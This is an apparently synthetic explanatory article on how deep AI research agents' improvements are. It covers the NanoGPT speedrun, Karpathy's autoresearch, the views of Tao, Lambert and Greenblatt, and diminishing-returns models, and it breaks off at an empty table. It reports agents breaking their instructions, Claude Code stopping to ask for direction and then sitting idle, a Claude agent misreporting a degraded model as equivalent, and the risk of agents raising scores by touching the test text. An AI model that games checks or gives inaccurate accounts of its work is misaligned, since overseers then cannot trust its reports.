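# Whether AI research agents mostly find easy improvements, and how to measure it

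## What research agents do and why the depth of their results matters

A research agent is an AI system that proposes a change to technical work, runs an experiment, reads the result and repeats, without a person directing each step. Most consist of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a program that lets the model edit files and start jobs on a computer. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, call this program a scaffold, and others call it a harness.

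Since 2025 several groups have set such agents to work on AI research itself, and the agents have improved quickly. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents record-holding training code in mid-2025 and asked them to make it faster, the agents recovered on average less than a fifth of the speed-up that human contributors had gone on to find. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two commercial coding agents that beat the human record of the day in a closely related contest. It is still an open question what kind of improvements agents find. A common view is that they mostly find easy ones, but what is easy for an agent may not be easy for a person. A tireless agent may find an improvement that no person would have had the patience to look for, and people also find improvements that agents miss.

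### The loop

A person gives the agent some code, a score to improve and a budget. In one task from *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the code trains a small language model, and the score is the number of training steps before the model reaches a set quality. The agent may edit only one file and may not change the training data, the model's architecture or the batch size (how much text the model processes per step). A script runs the training, stops when the model reaches the target and prints the step count, which is 3,325 for the original code. Any version that never reaches the target gets a penalty score above 7,000. The agent edits the file, runs the script, keeps the change if the count falls and discards it otherwise, then repeats. Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, applies the same loop to training runs fixed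 at five minutes, which allows about a dozen experiments an hour (*karpathy/autoresearch*).

Designs differ in how the agent picks its next attempt. Zhao and colleagues tried several fixed search rules. Under one rule, the agent writes three first drafts. On each later turn, it has an even chance of repairing a version that crashed; otherwise, it works on the best version so far. It stops after producing 20 versions. Newer agents mostly choose for themselves. The two in Prime Intellect's experiment, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, completed about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using roughly 14,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. They kept a written log so that an agent could resume its work after its working memory filled up. Some agents also experiment outside the loop. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes models that simulated a new training method on synthetic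 inputs before trying it in a full run.

People still intervene in the agents' work. Prime Intellect's staff did so about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or needed a restart. In its first session, Claude Code violated its written instructions by stopping to ask for direction, then sat idle for about 22 hours.

The parts that the agent may not edit matter as much as the score. In a task from *JANUS* (2026), the agent can rewrite nearly everything about how a model trains, but it may not change the data preparation, the test text or the code that computes the score. An agent with access to the test could raise its score without improving anything. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) therefore counts any script that alters the test text as a failure.

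### Loss, seeds and noise

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each training step, the model predicts the next token at many points in a batch of text, and a rule called the optimizer uses the prediction errors to adjust the parameters so that the errors get smaller.

Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on text that it did not train on. For each token in that text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then takes the natural logarithm and reverses the sign. The loss is the average over all N tokens:

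L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A perfect predictor would score 0. A model guessing at random among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 would score about 10.8. A loss of 3.28 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. Some tasks, including the one in *JANUS*, instead measure error in bits per byte of text, which makes it easier to compare models with different vocabularies.

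Two runs of identical code end at different losses because training starts from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. A lucky seed can make a useless change look good, and this is more likely to mislead an agent that tries many changes and keeps whichever scores best. If an agent tests 100 useless changes with one run each, the best result will on average beat the true mean by about two and a half standard deviations of the noise, and an agent that trusts that result will mistake it for a real improvement.

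A progress curve that shows only an agent's best score so far tends to overstate what the agent achieved. The remedy is re-validation, which means rerunning the claimed improvement many times with fresh seeds and averaging the results. *Prime Agent* averages over eight runs as standard, which cuts the noise to about a third of a single run's. Even so, the effect of swapping one harness for another was small compared with the experiment's noise.

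### The NanoGPT speedrun

Much of the evidence on research agents comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan set up in 2024. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) defines the task as training a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 or lower, as fast as possible, on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The target matches Karpathy's re-creation of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, which took 45 minutes to train on the same hardware. Because every record builds on published code, anyone can take the program as it stood on a given date, start an agent from there, and compare the result with what people did next.

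Entrants may not change the stream of training or test tokens, and they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss is 3.28 or below. If the true average were higher, results that good would turn up less than once in 100 tries. Jordan later banned certain compiler settings that saved a few seconds of timed training but required a long untimed preparation. Almost everything else is allowed. The token rule excludes some good ideas. In January 2025 one participant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record, with a more efficient vocabulary, but the run stayed off the official list because a new vocabulary changes the tokens.

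The NanoGPT speedrun record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under 3 in January 2025. It stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*). A long run of small improvements followed, most of which cut the time by 0.3% to 3%. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then lists one entry, a bundle of many changes, that cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. On October 28, 2026, Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds. Brunborg's method uses the machine's idle CPUs to handle a large table of which tokens tend to follow which short sequences in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The time has fallen about 400-fold since the contest began.

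That is the main track, which scores training time. A separate optimizer track scores the number of training steps. Prime Intellect explains that the data and model architecture on this track are the same for everyone, and entrants may change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initial parameter values and a few other settings. Faster GPU code accounts for many records on the main track but doesn't improve the score on this one. A change can also improve the score on one track and worsen it on the other. For example, an optimizer that needs 5% fewer steps but takes 10% longer per step makes training about 4.5% slower.

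The optimizer track suits agents, and Prime Intellect has since run 153 autonomous attempts on it with 18 models. The best result on Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* is 2,726 steps, by Anthropic's Fable 5. That closes 81.7% of the gap between the starting code and the human record, which is about 2,600 steps, judging from the board's percentages. The human record was 2,990 steps when agents first beat it in the May experiment, and people have since lowered it well below that.

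### Rate, reach and depth

The complaint that agents only find easy improvements can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. An agent's rate is how quickly it finds the improvements within its ability, per dollar spent. Its reach is the share of all remaining improvements that it could find with unlimited spending. The depth of an idea is how non-obvious it is.

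Rate and reach can rank agents differently when one starts fast and stalls while another starts slowly and keeps going. This happened with two of Anthropic's models on Prime Intellect's board, which ran in the same harness. After 24 hours, Sonnet 5 had got down to 3,120 steps and Opus 4.8 to 3,180. Sonnet 5 then cut only 15 more steps, ending at 3,105 after two days, while Opus 4.8 reached 3,018 after three. A one-day test would therefore have put Sonnet 5 ahead. The comparison is loose because the runs differ in length and the board shows each model's best. It also does not establish either model's ceiling, the level at which progress stops because the agent has found all it can.

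Reach is also hard to measure because it is a share of the improvements that remain, and nobody has a list of those. Brunborg's table of hints removed 83% of the speedrun's remaining time in one step. Before that, someone looking at the speedrun in early 2026, after a year of gains of about a percent each, could reasonably have concluded that little was left. An agent that had found nine-tenths of the improvements known at that point would have had a much smaller reach than it seemed, because such a large improvement was still missing from the list.

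The depth of an improvement is easy to confuse with its size. In November 2024 a contributor to the speedrun replaced the program's attention code, which relates each token to earlier ones, with FlexAttention, a ready-made component of the PyTorch software library. The contributor also let the model read much longer stretches of text. Together these changes cut the time by 30%, from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Much later, a contributor invented a form of attention for the contest, called Paired Head Attention, which cut the time by 3.1%, from 112.7 to 109.2 seconds. In percentage terms, the earlier change, which used an existing component, saved about ten times as much as the invention. Installing a newer version of PyTorch once saved 8%, and Zhao and colleagues left that record out of their benchmark because it involved nothing else to reproduce.

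An original idea can also produce a large gain. Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and collaborators brought to the contest in October 2024, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Many gains are neither large nor original. *Aster* (2026) describes an agent that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds by refining low-level GPU code and removing repeated calculations.

An agent's total speed-up is therefore weak evidence of how deep its ideas are. Even an agent with no original ideas could make most of the remaining discoveries in a field if most of them are routine.

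A second saved counts the same whether the idea behind it is deep or shallow, but depth matters partly because a deep idea tends to make more shallow improvements possible. After Muon arrived, two of the next three speedrun records were refinements of it. Muon is now the reference optimizer on the optimizer track, and the best solutions that Codex and Claude Code assembled there build on this human idea, consisting largely of variants such as NorMuon and Contra-Muon.

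The other reason is that some improvements are useful in more settings than others. Zhao and colleagues note that Muon later helped train much larger models. Jordan concedes that some of the contest's tricks probably won't scale, but the full set did carry over once. The October 2024 code, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the larger GPT-2 on a standard test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Depth doesn't guarantee transfer, though. A faster GPU routine may be useful everywhere, even if a clever new layer helps only in the contest.

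### What depends on the answer

Suppose human researchers on their own halve the cost of training a given model every year, so that it falls 8-fold in three years. If agents quickly find one extra halving and then nothing more, the cost falls 16-fold over the same period, and in every later year it is half what it would have been without agents. This one-time saving is useful, but it doesn't change the pace of research.

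If the agents instead keep finding improvements fast enough for a halving every six months, the total after three years is 64-fold and their lead over unaided researchers keeps growing. Besides a high rate, a lasting speed-up requires either that the agents have a long reach or that new improvements they can find keep appearing.

In the remaining case, the gains feed back into the agents. Cheaper training yields better agents, which find the next halving of its cost sooner. If the first halving took 12 months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of halvings would take less than 48 months in total. In practice, chips, data or ideas would run out at some point. But even a few rounds would leave developers and governments far less time to test each generation of systems before the next arrived. Whether this could happen depends on whether each round of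 gains improves the agents by more than it depletes the improvements left to find.

Depth matters in the last two cases because it affects the supply of new ideas. Prime Intellect found that its agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving. If that holds more widely, the pace of research will depend on how fast people come up with new ideas. Suppose routine work takes up half the time in a research project and original work the other half, with each waiting on the other. Agents that did all the routine work instantly would double the project's speed, and adding more agents wouldn't increase it further.

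## What Karpathy, Tao, Lambert and Greenblatt have claimed

Much of the debate goes back to remarks that Andrej Karpathy, Terence Tao, Nathan Lambert and Ryan Greenblatt made in early 2026. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, name the four among those who say that agents advance research on their own but find only easy improvements. All four use AI tools in their own work and expected the tools to improve, but they differ over what holds agents back.

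### Karpathy: real gains, but no new research

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a small program for training a chatbot from scratch, and he runs a speed contest alongside it. The contest measures how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 language tests. In early March 2026, Karpathy left a private version of autoresearch working on a small 12-layer nanochat model for two days. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then put the changes into a 24-layer model, which cut the contest time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

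The agent's record is unlikely to be luck. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy lists the CORE scores from seven identical runs of the previous record, which was set by humans. They range from 0.251 to 0.268, and their average beat the passing mark of 0.2565 by only 0.0006, well within the noise. The agent's version averaged 0.2690 over five runs. If its scores vary as much from run to run as the earlier ones did, its margin over the passing mark is more than five times the uncertainty in its average. The evidence for the agent's record is therefore stronger than the evidence for the one it replaced. The larger model was also a fresh test, since the agent had chosen its changes on the small one.

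| Date in 2026 | Main change | Found by | Hours | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Starting point | Karpathy | 3.04 | |
| February 2 | Lower-precision arithmetic | Karpathy | 2.91 | 4% |
| February 5 | Twice as much text per training step | Karpathy | 2.76 | 5% |
| March 4 | A different training dataset | A contributor, with Karpathy | 2.02 | 27% |
| March 9 | About 20 changes from autoresearch | Agent | 1.80 | 11% |
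| By March 19 | Second round of autoresearch | Agent | 1.65 | 8% |

The agent's first round saved more than two of the three earlier human steps did, but much less than the third, which was a switch to a new dataset. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a contributor found one that worked. In the public version of the project (Karpathy, 2026, *autoresearch*), the agent may edit only the training file, not the data. If the private version had the same rule, the agent could not have switched datasets, the largest improvement on the list, however capable it was.

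Most of the agent's changes were corrections of settings and oversights. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog's summary of Karpathy's announcement, lists the main ones:

- The attention code lacked a scaling factor, so each token spread its attention too thinly over the others. The agent added one.
- One group of parameters, the value embeddings, had no regularization, a restraint that stops a model from fitting its training text too closely.
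- Some layers could look back over too short a stretch of text.
- The optimizer's constants, the schedule for shrinking parameters during training and the parameters' starting values all needed adjustment.

An expert would recognize each of these adjustments as routine, but Karpathy had missed them all, even though he has trained neural networks for about two decades and had already tuned this code by hand. Cunningham and Shetty quote him as saying that the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)" but that the adjustments were real and added up.

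The remark about timid agents comes from a discussion of the public version on the forum Hacker News, which began around March 8. Karpathy wrote that the models seemed unwilling to pursue a research direction creatively, and that they felt "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended. Karpathy called the lack of novel research "half capability issue and half skill issue", meaning that the person writing the instructions was partly to blame. Karpathy had deliberately kept the instructions bare to see what agents do by default. Karpathy had also had some early success with a "chief scientist" agent that studied past results, looked for related papers and gave other agents a list of experiments.

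One reader in that discussion objected that the last improvement in the project's published chart was just a lucky change of random seed, from 42 to 137. (The chart came from a smaller demonstration, separate from the 700 experiments.) Another asked whether the agent did any better than Bayesian optimization, a standard automatic method that uses earlier results to choose which numerical settings to try next. Karpathy replied that an agent can rewrite any part of the code, can find a good setting without a large parallel sweep, and needs nobody to operate it. Those are reasons an agent might do better, but only a trial of both methods on the same budget would show whether it does. A conventional tuner would probably have found better optimizer constants, but it would not have found the missing scaling factor unless someone had already thought of adding one to the list of settings.

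The second round bears on the "skill issue". Karpathy described it on March 19 in another Hacker News thread, hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026). The instructions now told the agent to look for inspiration in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent did more tuning and also wrote new code to change the model's architecture. Some of these changes helped, including the smear gate and the backout skip connection. A small change in the instructions had widened the kind of improvement the agent found, although the ideas still came from a contest in which people had done most of the inventing.

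Karpathy thought easy gains mattered. Kahn quotes his forecast that every leading AI company will have swarms of agents tune small models and move the most promising ideas to larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges". Karpathy also expected the method to work for any score that takes little enough compute to calculate. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, soon tried a variant of it on Liquid, a 20-year-old program for generating web pages. Hundreds of people had worked on Liquid, but they had evidently left many easy gains. Willison (2026), in *3 posts tagged “autoresearch”*, reports that about 120 experiments made it 53% faster on its benchmarks. One change stored the text of the numbers 0 to 999 in advance so that the program didn't have to rebuild it each time.

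In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first phase of training a language model, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). The move is consistent with the forecast but isn't evidence that agents have become more original.

### Tao: jumping machines and the long tail

The mathematician Terence Tao based a similar claim on the Erdős problems, about 1,100 mathematical questions that Paul Erdős left behind. Cunningham and Shetty quote Tao as saying that AI is good at "systematically exploring this long tail and knocking off the easiest of the problems". Tao gave a fuller version in March 2026 in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By then AI had helped to solve about 50 of the problems, and about 600 remained open.

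Nearly all of the 50 problems had almost no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result. Models had solved problems without human help for about a month, but then stopped doing so. Tao knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every open problem. They produced minor observations and some solutions already in the literature, but no new solution by AI alone.

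Tao compared the models to jumping machines let loose at night in a mountain range with walls of every height. They can jump two meters, higher than any person can, so they soon clear the lowest walls, but they cannot jump partway up a higher wall, hold on and continue from there. Mathematicians routinely work in this gradual way, trying an idea, seeing where it fails, adjusting it and slowly mapping out what works. Tao had found the models about as reliable as a mathematician at applying standard techniques. When all of those failed, the models' suggestions usually wasted more time than they saved.

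Tao also warned that people mostly hear about the successes. In systematic studies, an AI tool solved a given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time, but even that rate produces a steady supply of impressive results if the tool is tried on enough problems. He wanted standard sets of challenge problems so that the evidence would not be limited to the successes AI companies choose to publish.

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, three sweeps of 600 problems would have produced about 18 solutions, but they produced none. The chance of success must therefore have varied widely between problems. The models could solve a few, most of which had already been solved by then. They had little or no chance on the rest, and trying again would not have helped much. This is consistent with the models having limited reach, although a sweep may also give each problem too little time to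 show what a model could do with more.

Patel suggested a more optimistic reading: once models reach a given level, they can tackle every problem at that level at once, which no human expert can do. Tao agreed, and proposed that mathematicians set out much broader classes of problems, let AI solve the easy ones and have human experts work on the hard ones that remain. He also expected that the next big advance in models might allow them to solve a few more of the hard problems, so his claim applied to the models of early 2026 and not necessarily to later ones.

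### Lambert: lossy self-improvement

In March 2026, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, argued in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that friction would use up part of each gain in AI, so that in hindsight progress would look "more linear than exponential". He named three sources of friction: narrow targets, too many agents working in parallel, and competition for resources inside companies. He was responding to the many people in AI who expect recursive self-improvement, in which gains feed back into the agents, and who expect AI to far outstrip people soon. Lambert accepted that models were becoming central to AI development and expected rapid progress that year.

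The argument about narrow targets is that agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together and balance many scores. A model with a lower loss isn't always more useful to the people who work with it. Lambert heard similar promises as a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, when a field called AutoML set out to design neural networks automatically. AutoML never changed Lambert's own job. Karpathy thinks the comparison is unfair. Kahn quotes Karpathy calling the older architecture searches "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments.

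Willison describes a project that illustrates Lambert's worry. Dan Woods used a variant of autoresearch to get a very large language model running on a laptop. Claude ran 90 experiments and produced a version that stored most of the model's parameters in 2 bits each and generated more than 5.5 tokens per second. Claude reported that its output was indistinguishable from that of a 4-bit version. Woods later went back to 4 bits, at 4.36 tokens per second, because the 2-bit version turned out to be unable to use software tools properly. Users needed that ability, and Claude's tests had missed the problem. In the nanochat run, by contrast, the agent selected changes by validation loss alone, and the resulting model also did better on CORE's 22 tests. How much a narrow target misleads an agent seems to vary a good deal from task to task.

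On parallel agents, Lambert appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. Suppose a share p of a job can be divided among n workers, while the rest has to happen in sequence. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a research project can be divided among agents, 10 agents make it 5.3 times as fast and 100 agents make it 9.2 times as fast. More agents can never make it more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Lambert says this remaining part consists of the judgment of a few top researchers and the time that experiments take. One researcher can direct three or four agents, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert added that copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, so extra agents partly repeat one another's work, which this calculation doesn't take into account.

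The thread that hopechong started discusses a trial that gave an autoresearch agent 16 GPUs at once. One reader calculated from the published results that this agent took an eighth of the time a single-GPU agent needed to make the same progress, so it used twice as much computing. If Amdahl's law applied to that search, a fifteenth of the work was sequential, and no number of GPUs would have made it more than 15 times as fast. One trial is weak evidence, and this one added GPUs rather than agents.

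Lambert's use of the law assumes that p stays fixed, but p could change if agents learn to choose experiments well and so take over part of the sequential work. Cutting the sequential share from 10% to 5% doubles the maximum speed-up to 20. Lambert's argument therefore depends on agents remaining poor at the work researchers now keep for themselves.

The argument about resources is the most modest of the three. Someone has to decide which projects get scarce computing power, and Lambert doubted that a company would give agents billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments from start to finish. He called this friction over allocation minor but permanent. The local improvements agents were making at the time used less than $1 million of computing a day.

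Lambert expected agents to take over most engineering, then routine research such as choosing settings and running small experiments. He was less sure about what would come after that, because a new paradigm might need discoveries that no amount of incremental improvement would produce.

### Greenblatt: a week's work, on one kind of task

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is the only one of the four who measured an agent's progress by how long a person would take to match it. Greenblatt built a harness for long autonomous projects and used it to run an agent that tried to improve something in AI research that people had already optimized well. Cunningham and Shetty quote Greenblatt's tentative estimate that the agent got about as far as a strong professional would in a few days, or at most slightly more than a week. By Greenblatt's account, the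 agent had trouble finding good ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and much of the rest waiting for experiments to finish.

This is one person's estimate for one undisclosed task, and others have stretched it. Cunningham and Shetty say in one passage that agents are worth about a week of professional work on well-optimized algorithms, and in another that they are worth around a month.

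The same harness did far better on ordinary software. Greenblatt judged that agents had done roughly 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large projects, though the code was of low quality. He thought agents excel when work is easy and cheap to check and needs no new ideas. An agent can write tests, try something, and repair what fails, so a bad decision does little harm as long as the next test exposes it. Such checks also help AI companies train the models, because the companies can reward success automatically. For these tasks, Greenblatt tentatively estimated that AI could complete jobs that take a human between a month and several years with a 50% success rate, and he expected that length to grow to years or decades by the end of 2026.

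Most AI research doesn't fit that description. Experiments are often expensive, and someone has to judge which to run and what the results mean. Greenblatt thought agents' judgment about this was improving more slowly than their other skills, but that they could partly compensate by being very thorough.

One reader objected that these projects may be long without being hard. A big team could also have rebuilt a large program by fixing one failed test after another, even if each person worked for only a few days and knew little about the whole. On this view, an agent that finishes a year-long project has shown that it can do several hundred short jobs in a row. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that such agents could still speed up AI research a great deal. If this objection is right, agents would probably do worse on research that is hard to split up than their record on long software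 projects suggests.

Greenblatt used the same evidence to raise the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

### Where the four claims differ

Each claim implies a prediction that could turn out wrong.

| | What holds agents back | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Limited originality, partly the fault of the instructions | Left to themselves, agents find repairs, better settings and borrowed ideas | An agent invents a method that other researchers take up, as they did Muon |
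| Tao | Limited reach | Each generation of models solves a batch of problems and then stalls | One model keeps solving new problems at a steady rate as spending grows |
| Lambert | Narrow targets, and friction among agents and inside companies | Progress stays roughly linear while agents do more and more of the work | Progress keeps accelerating as companies add agents but no researchers |
| Greenblatt | Tasks that are costly to check or need new ideas | Agents do months of work where checking is cheap, and about a week's on well-optimized research problems | The gap between the two kinds of task closes |

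The nanochat result is compatible with every row. One person ran the agent, so the politics of a large company weren't a factor. The score took little compute to calculate, and Greenblatt expects agents to do well on tasks like that. The first round lasted two days and the second had new instructions, so we can't tell from them whether the agent would have stalled if Karpathy had left it running.

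Some of the claims differ on what would happen if a company gave the same agent ten times as much money for the same problem. Tao's account implies that the agent would gain little once it had found the easy improvements. Lambert's implies that it would gain something, but much less than tenfold. Karpathy's remarks suggest that part of the money would be better spent on improving the agent's instructions and giving it papers to read. For Greenblatt, the gain depends on how cheaply the agent can check its work.

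Lambert's prediction is the hardest to test because he does not specify what should grow linearly. If the cost of training a given model halves every year, the cost falls exponentially, but the number of halvings grows linearly. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore both claim that the same record supports their view. To settle the disagreement, they would have to agree beforehand on a measure of progress and on how fast it would have changed without agents.

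## Standard models of diminishing returns and how they are fitted

Economists who study growth also want to know how much progress a given amount of research should bring. Most start from one equation, in which a single number describes how fast returns diminish. Researchers have estimated that number for the US economy and for several kinds of software, including chess programs and logic solvers, and the highest estimate is more than ten times the lowest.

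### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones (1995) wanted to correct a flaw in earlier models of growth. In those models, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, so growth should have kept speeding up as research expanded. It had not done so in the industrialized economies. Jones's modified model allows research to become less productive as technology improves. In its usual form, the equation is

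(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · R^γ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, such as how many times faster a program runs than it did at the start. The left-hand side is A's growth rate.
- R is the research effort at a given moment, such as the number of people working on the problem.
- γ is the payoff from adding effort at one moment (many papers write λ instead). If γ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If γ is 0.5, they produce only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
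- β is the fishing-out exponent, which measures how fast further progress becomes harder. If β is 1, then once the technology is twice as good, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth. If β is 0, progress never becomes harder.
- θ is a constant that depends on the units.

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, writes the equation in terms of absolute additions to A, with an exponent φ equal to 1 − β. If β is between 0 and 1, research gets harder in the sense that each researcher adds a smaller percentage to A, though a larger absolute amount, than earlier researchers did. If β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too.

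When γ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by n percent a year, A's growth rate eventually settles at n/β. A single permanent increase in the share of people doing research therefore speeds up growth only temporarily. Technology ends up more advanced than it would have been, but this makes further progress harder, and growth returns to its old rate. Similarly, adding a fixed amount of agent effort once would speed up progress temporarily, while a lasting speedup would require effort to keep growing at a faster rate.

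To see how progress depends on total effort, multiply both sides of the equation by A^β and rearrange:

A^(β−1) dA = θ R^γ dt

Then add up both sides from the start (time 0) to time T:

A(T)^β − A(0)^β = βθ ∫ R^γ dt

If γ is 1, the integral is simply total effort E, measured for example in researcher-years. If E includes all the work since the field began, when A was negligible, the solution is A = (βθE)^(1/β), so technology grows as a power of total effort. When γ is not 1, a power law still holds as long as effort grows at a steady percentage rate, and the exponent is then the returns parameter:

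r = γ/β

A doubles r times for each doubling of total effort. If r is 1, A doubles once. If r is 0.5, A rises 1.4-fold, and doubling A takes four times the effort. The formula doesn't apply when β is 0, because r is then infinite and every unit of effort brings the same percentage gain regardless of past effort.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that β is above zero is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 18. Bloom and colleagues found rising effort and falling productivity everywhere they looked, across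 industries, products and firms.

For the whole US economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Because they had no direct count of researchers, they divided spending on intellectual property by an estimate of researchers' wages, based on the earnings of men with at least four years of college. Assuming γ is 1, they estimated β at about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. On that estimate, the economy needs almost nine times as much research in total to double its productivity.

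On the same measure, chips have an r of about 6, nearly twenty times the figure for the economy. In a short commentary on the work, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a critic counted about 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over the same period, or about 4.2 doublings, and 25 divided by 4.2 is about 6. Research productivity fell in both cases, so ideas can be getting harder to find whether returns are poor or excellent.

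The critic objected that Bloom and colleagues treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. The latest doubling added over 30 million times as much density as the first, so each researcher achieved far more than before in absolute terms. Both descriptions are correct and consistent with the equation. When β is between 0 and 1, percentage gains become harder while absolute gains become easier.

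A more serious objection is that the result for Moore's law depends on which firms' research spending goes into the count of researchers, as the blog Nintil points out. Intel's spending dominates the total, and including it makes the fall in productivity look much steeper. Bloom and colleagues used a baseline near the middle of their alternatives. Even so, if the fall comes mainly from one company, that company may have become worse at research without ideas becoming harder to find.

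### Fitting the equation step by step

Dividing one growth rate by another is not enough for a careful fit. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared several methods. Its best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test and record every improvement.

The first step is to choose a measure of output that can grow exponentially when effort does. This is usually efficiency, meaning how much less computing a program needs to reach the same result. For a speed contest, efficiency can be measured as the starting time divided by the current time. Chess programs have Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these into efficiency by working out how much extra computing time an older version would need to play as well as a newer one. In their conversion, a gain of about 99 Elo points equals a doubling of efficiency.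 Any efficiency figure is an average, because an improvement may save far more computing on large problems than on small ones.

The next step is to estimate the inputs. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the project's network for trying out proposed changes. In other cases there may be several reasonable choices, such as counting the people who work on leading chess programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and this makes r look lower. Spending can also mislead, because a company that doubles its research budget while salaries rise gets less than twice the research.

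Then take logs, which turns the Jones equation into a straight-line relationship:

ln(growth rate) = ln θ + γ ln R − β ln A

An ordinary regression can then estimate γ and β. It needs frequent data and an output that always rises, because zero has no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so the method fails on that data. Erdil and colleagues instead used maximum likelihood. They added random noise to the Jones equation and searched for the values that made the observed record most probable. For Stockfish, they allowed the noise to include sudden jumps, because the program's efficiency rose sharply in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

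The Jones equation is only one candidate, and plotting the data helps to show whether another curve would fit better. There are three simple possibilities:

- With a constant percentage return, A = A₀e^(kE), and plotting the log of A against total effort gives a straight line.
- With a power law, A = cE^r, and the line is straight when both axes are logarithmic. Its slope is r.
- With a ceiling, A = C − (C − A₀)e^(−kE), and the curve flattens on either plot as A approaches C.

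In these formulas, k sets the pace, c is a constant, A₀ is the starting level and C is the ceiling. The ceiling curve has an extra adjustable parameter, which alone usually lets it fit the data more closely, so a fair comparison has to penalize it. A baseline in which effort has no effect (γ = 0) is also useful. If a model using the chosen measure of effort can't do better than that baseline, the estimate of r means little.

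The last step is to test the curves on later data, by fitting each one to the early part of the record and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Holding out randomly chosen points is a much weaker test, because very different curves can agree closely between the points they were fitted to. Erdil and colleagues fitted their Stockfish model to the first 80% of the data. It assigned the remaining 20% about 16 times the probability that the baseline did, which is a real but modest advantage. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell in the early part. With an earlier cut-off, the result would have depended mostly on which model happened to assign a higher probability to a jump.

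### Estimates for software

For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimated γ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The low γ means that parallel work adds much less than continued work. In the long run, doubling the number of tests per day would multiply efficiency by about 1.8, while keeping the number steady for twice as long would multiply it by about 4.3. This fits Lambert's point that extra agents partly repeat one another's work, although a test on Fishtest is not equivalent to an agent.

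A cruder method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing, gives a very different answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. This method is safe when effort and technology have both grown at steady rates for a long time. If testing had stayed constant, Stockfish would still have improved, but r would have been undefined because the growth rate of testing would have been zero.

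Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for the US economy, using the data from Bloom and colleagues, and for four more areas of software:

| Field | Period | Measure of effort | r by dividing growth rates | Fitted r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
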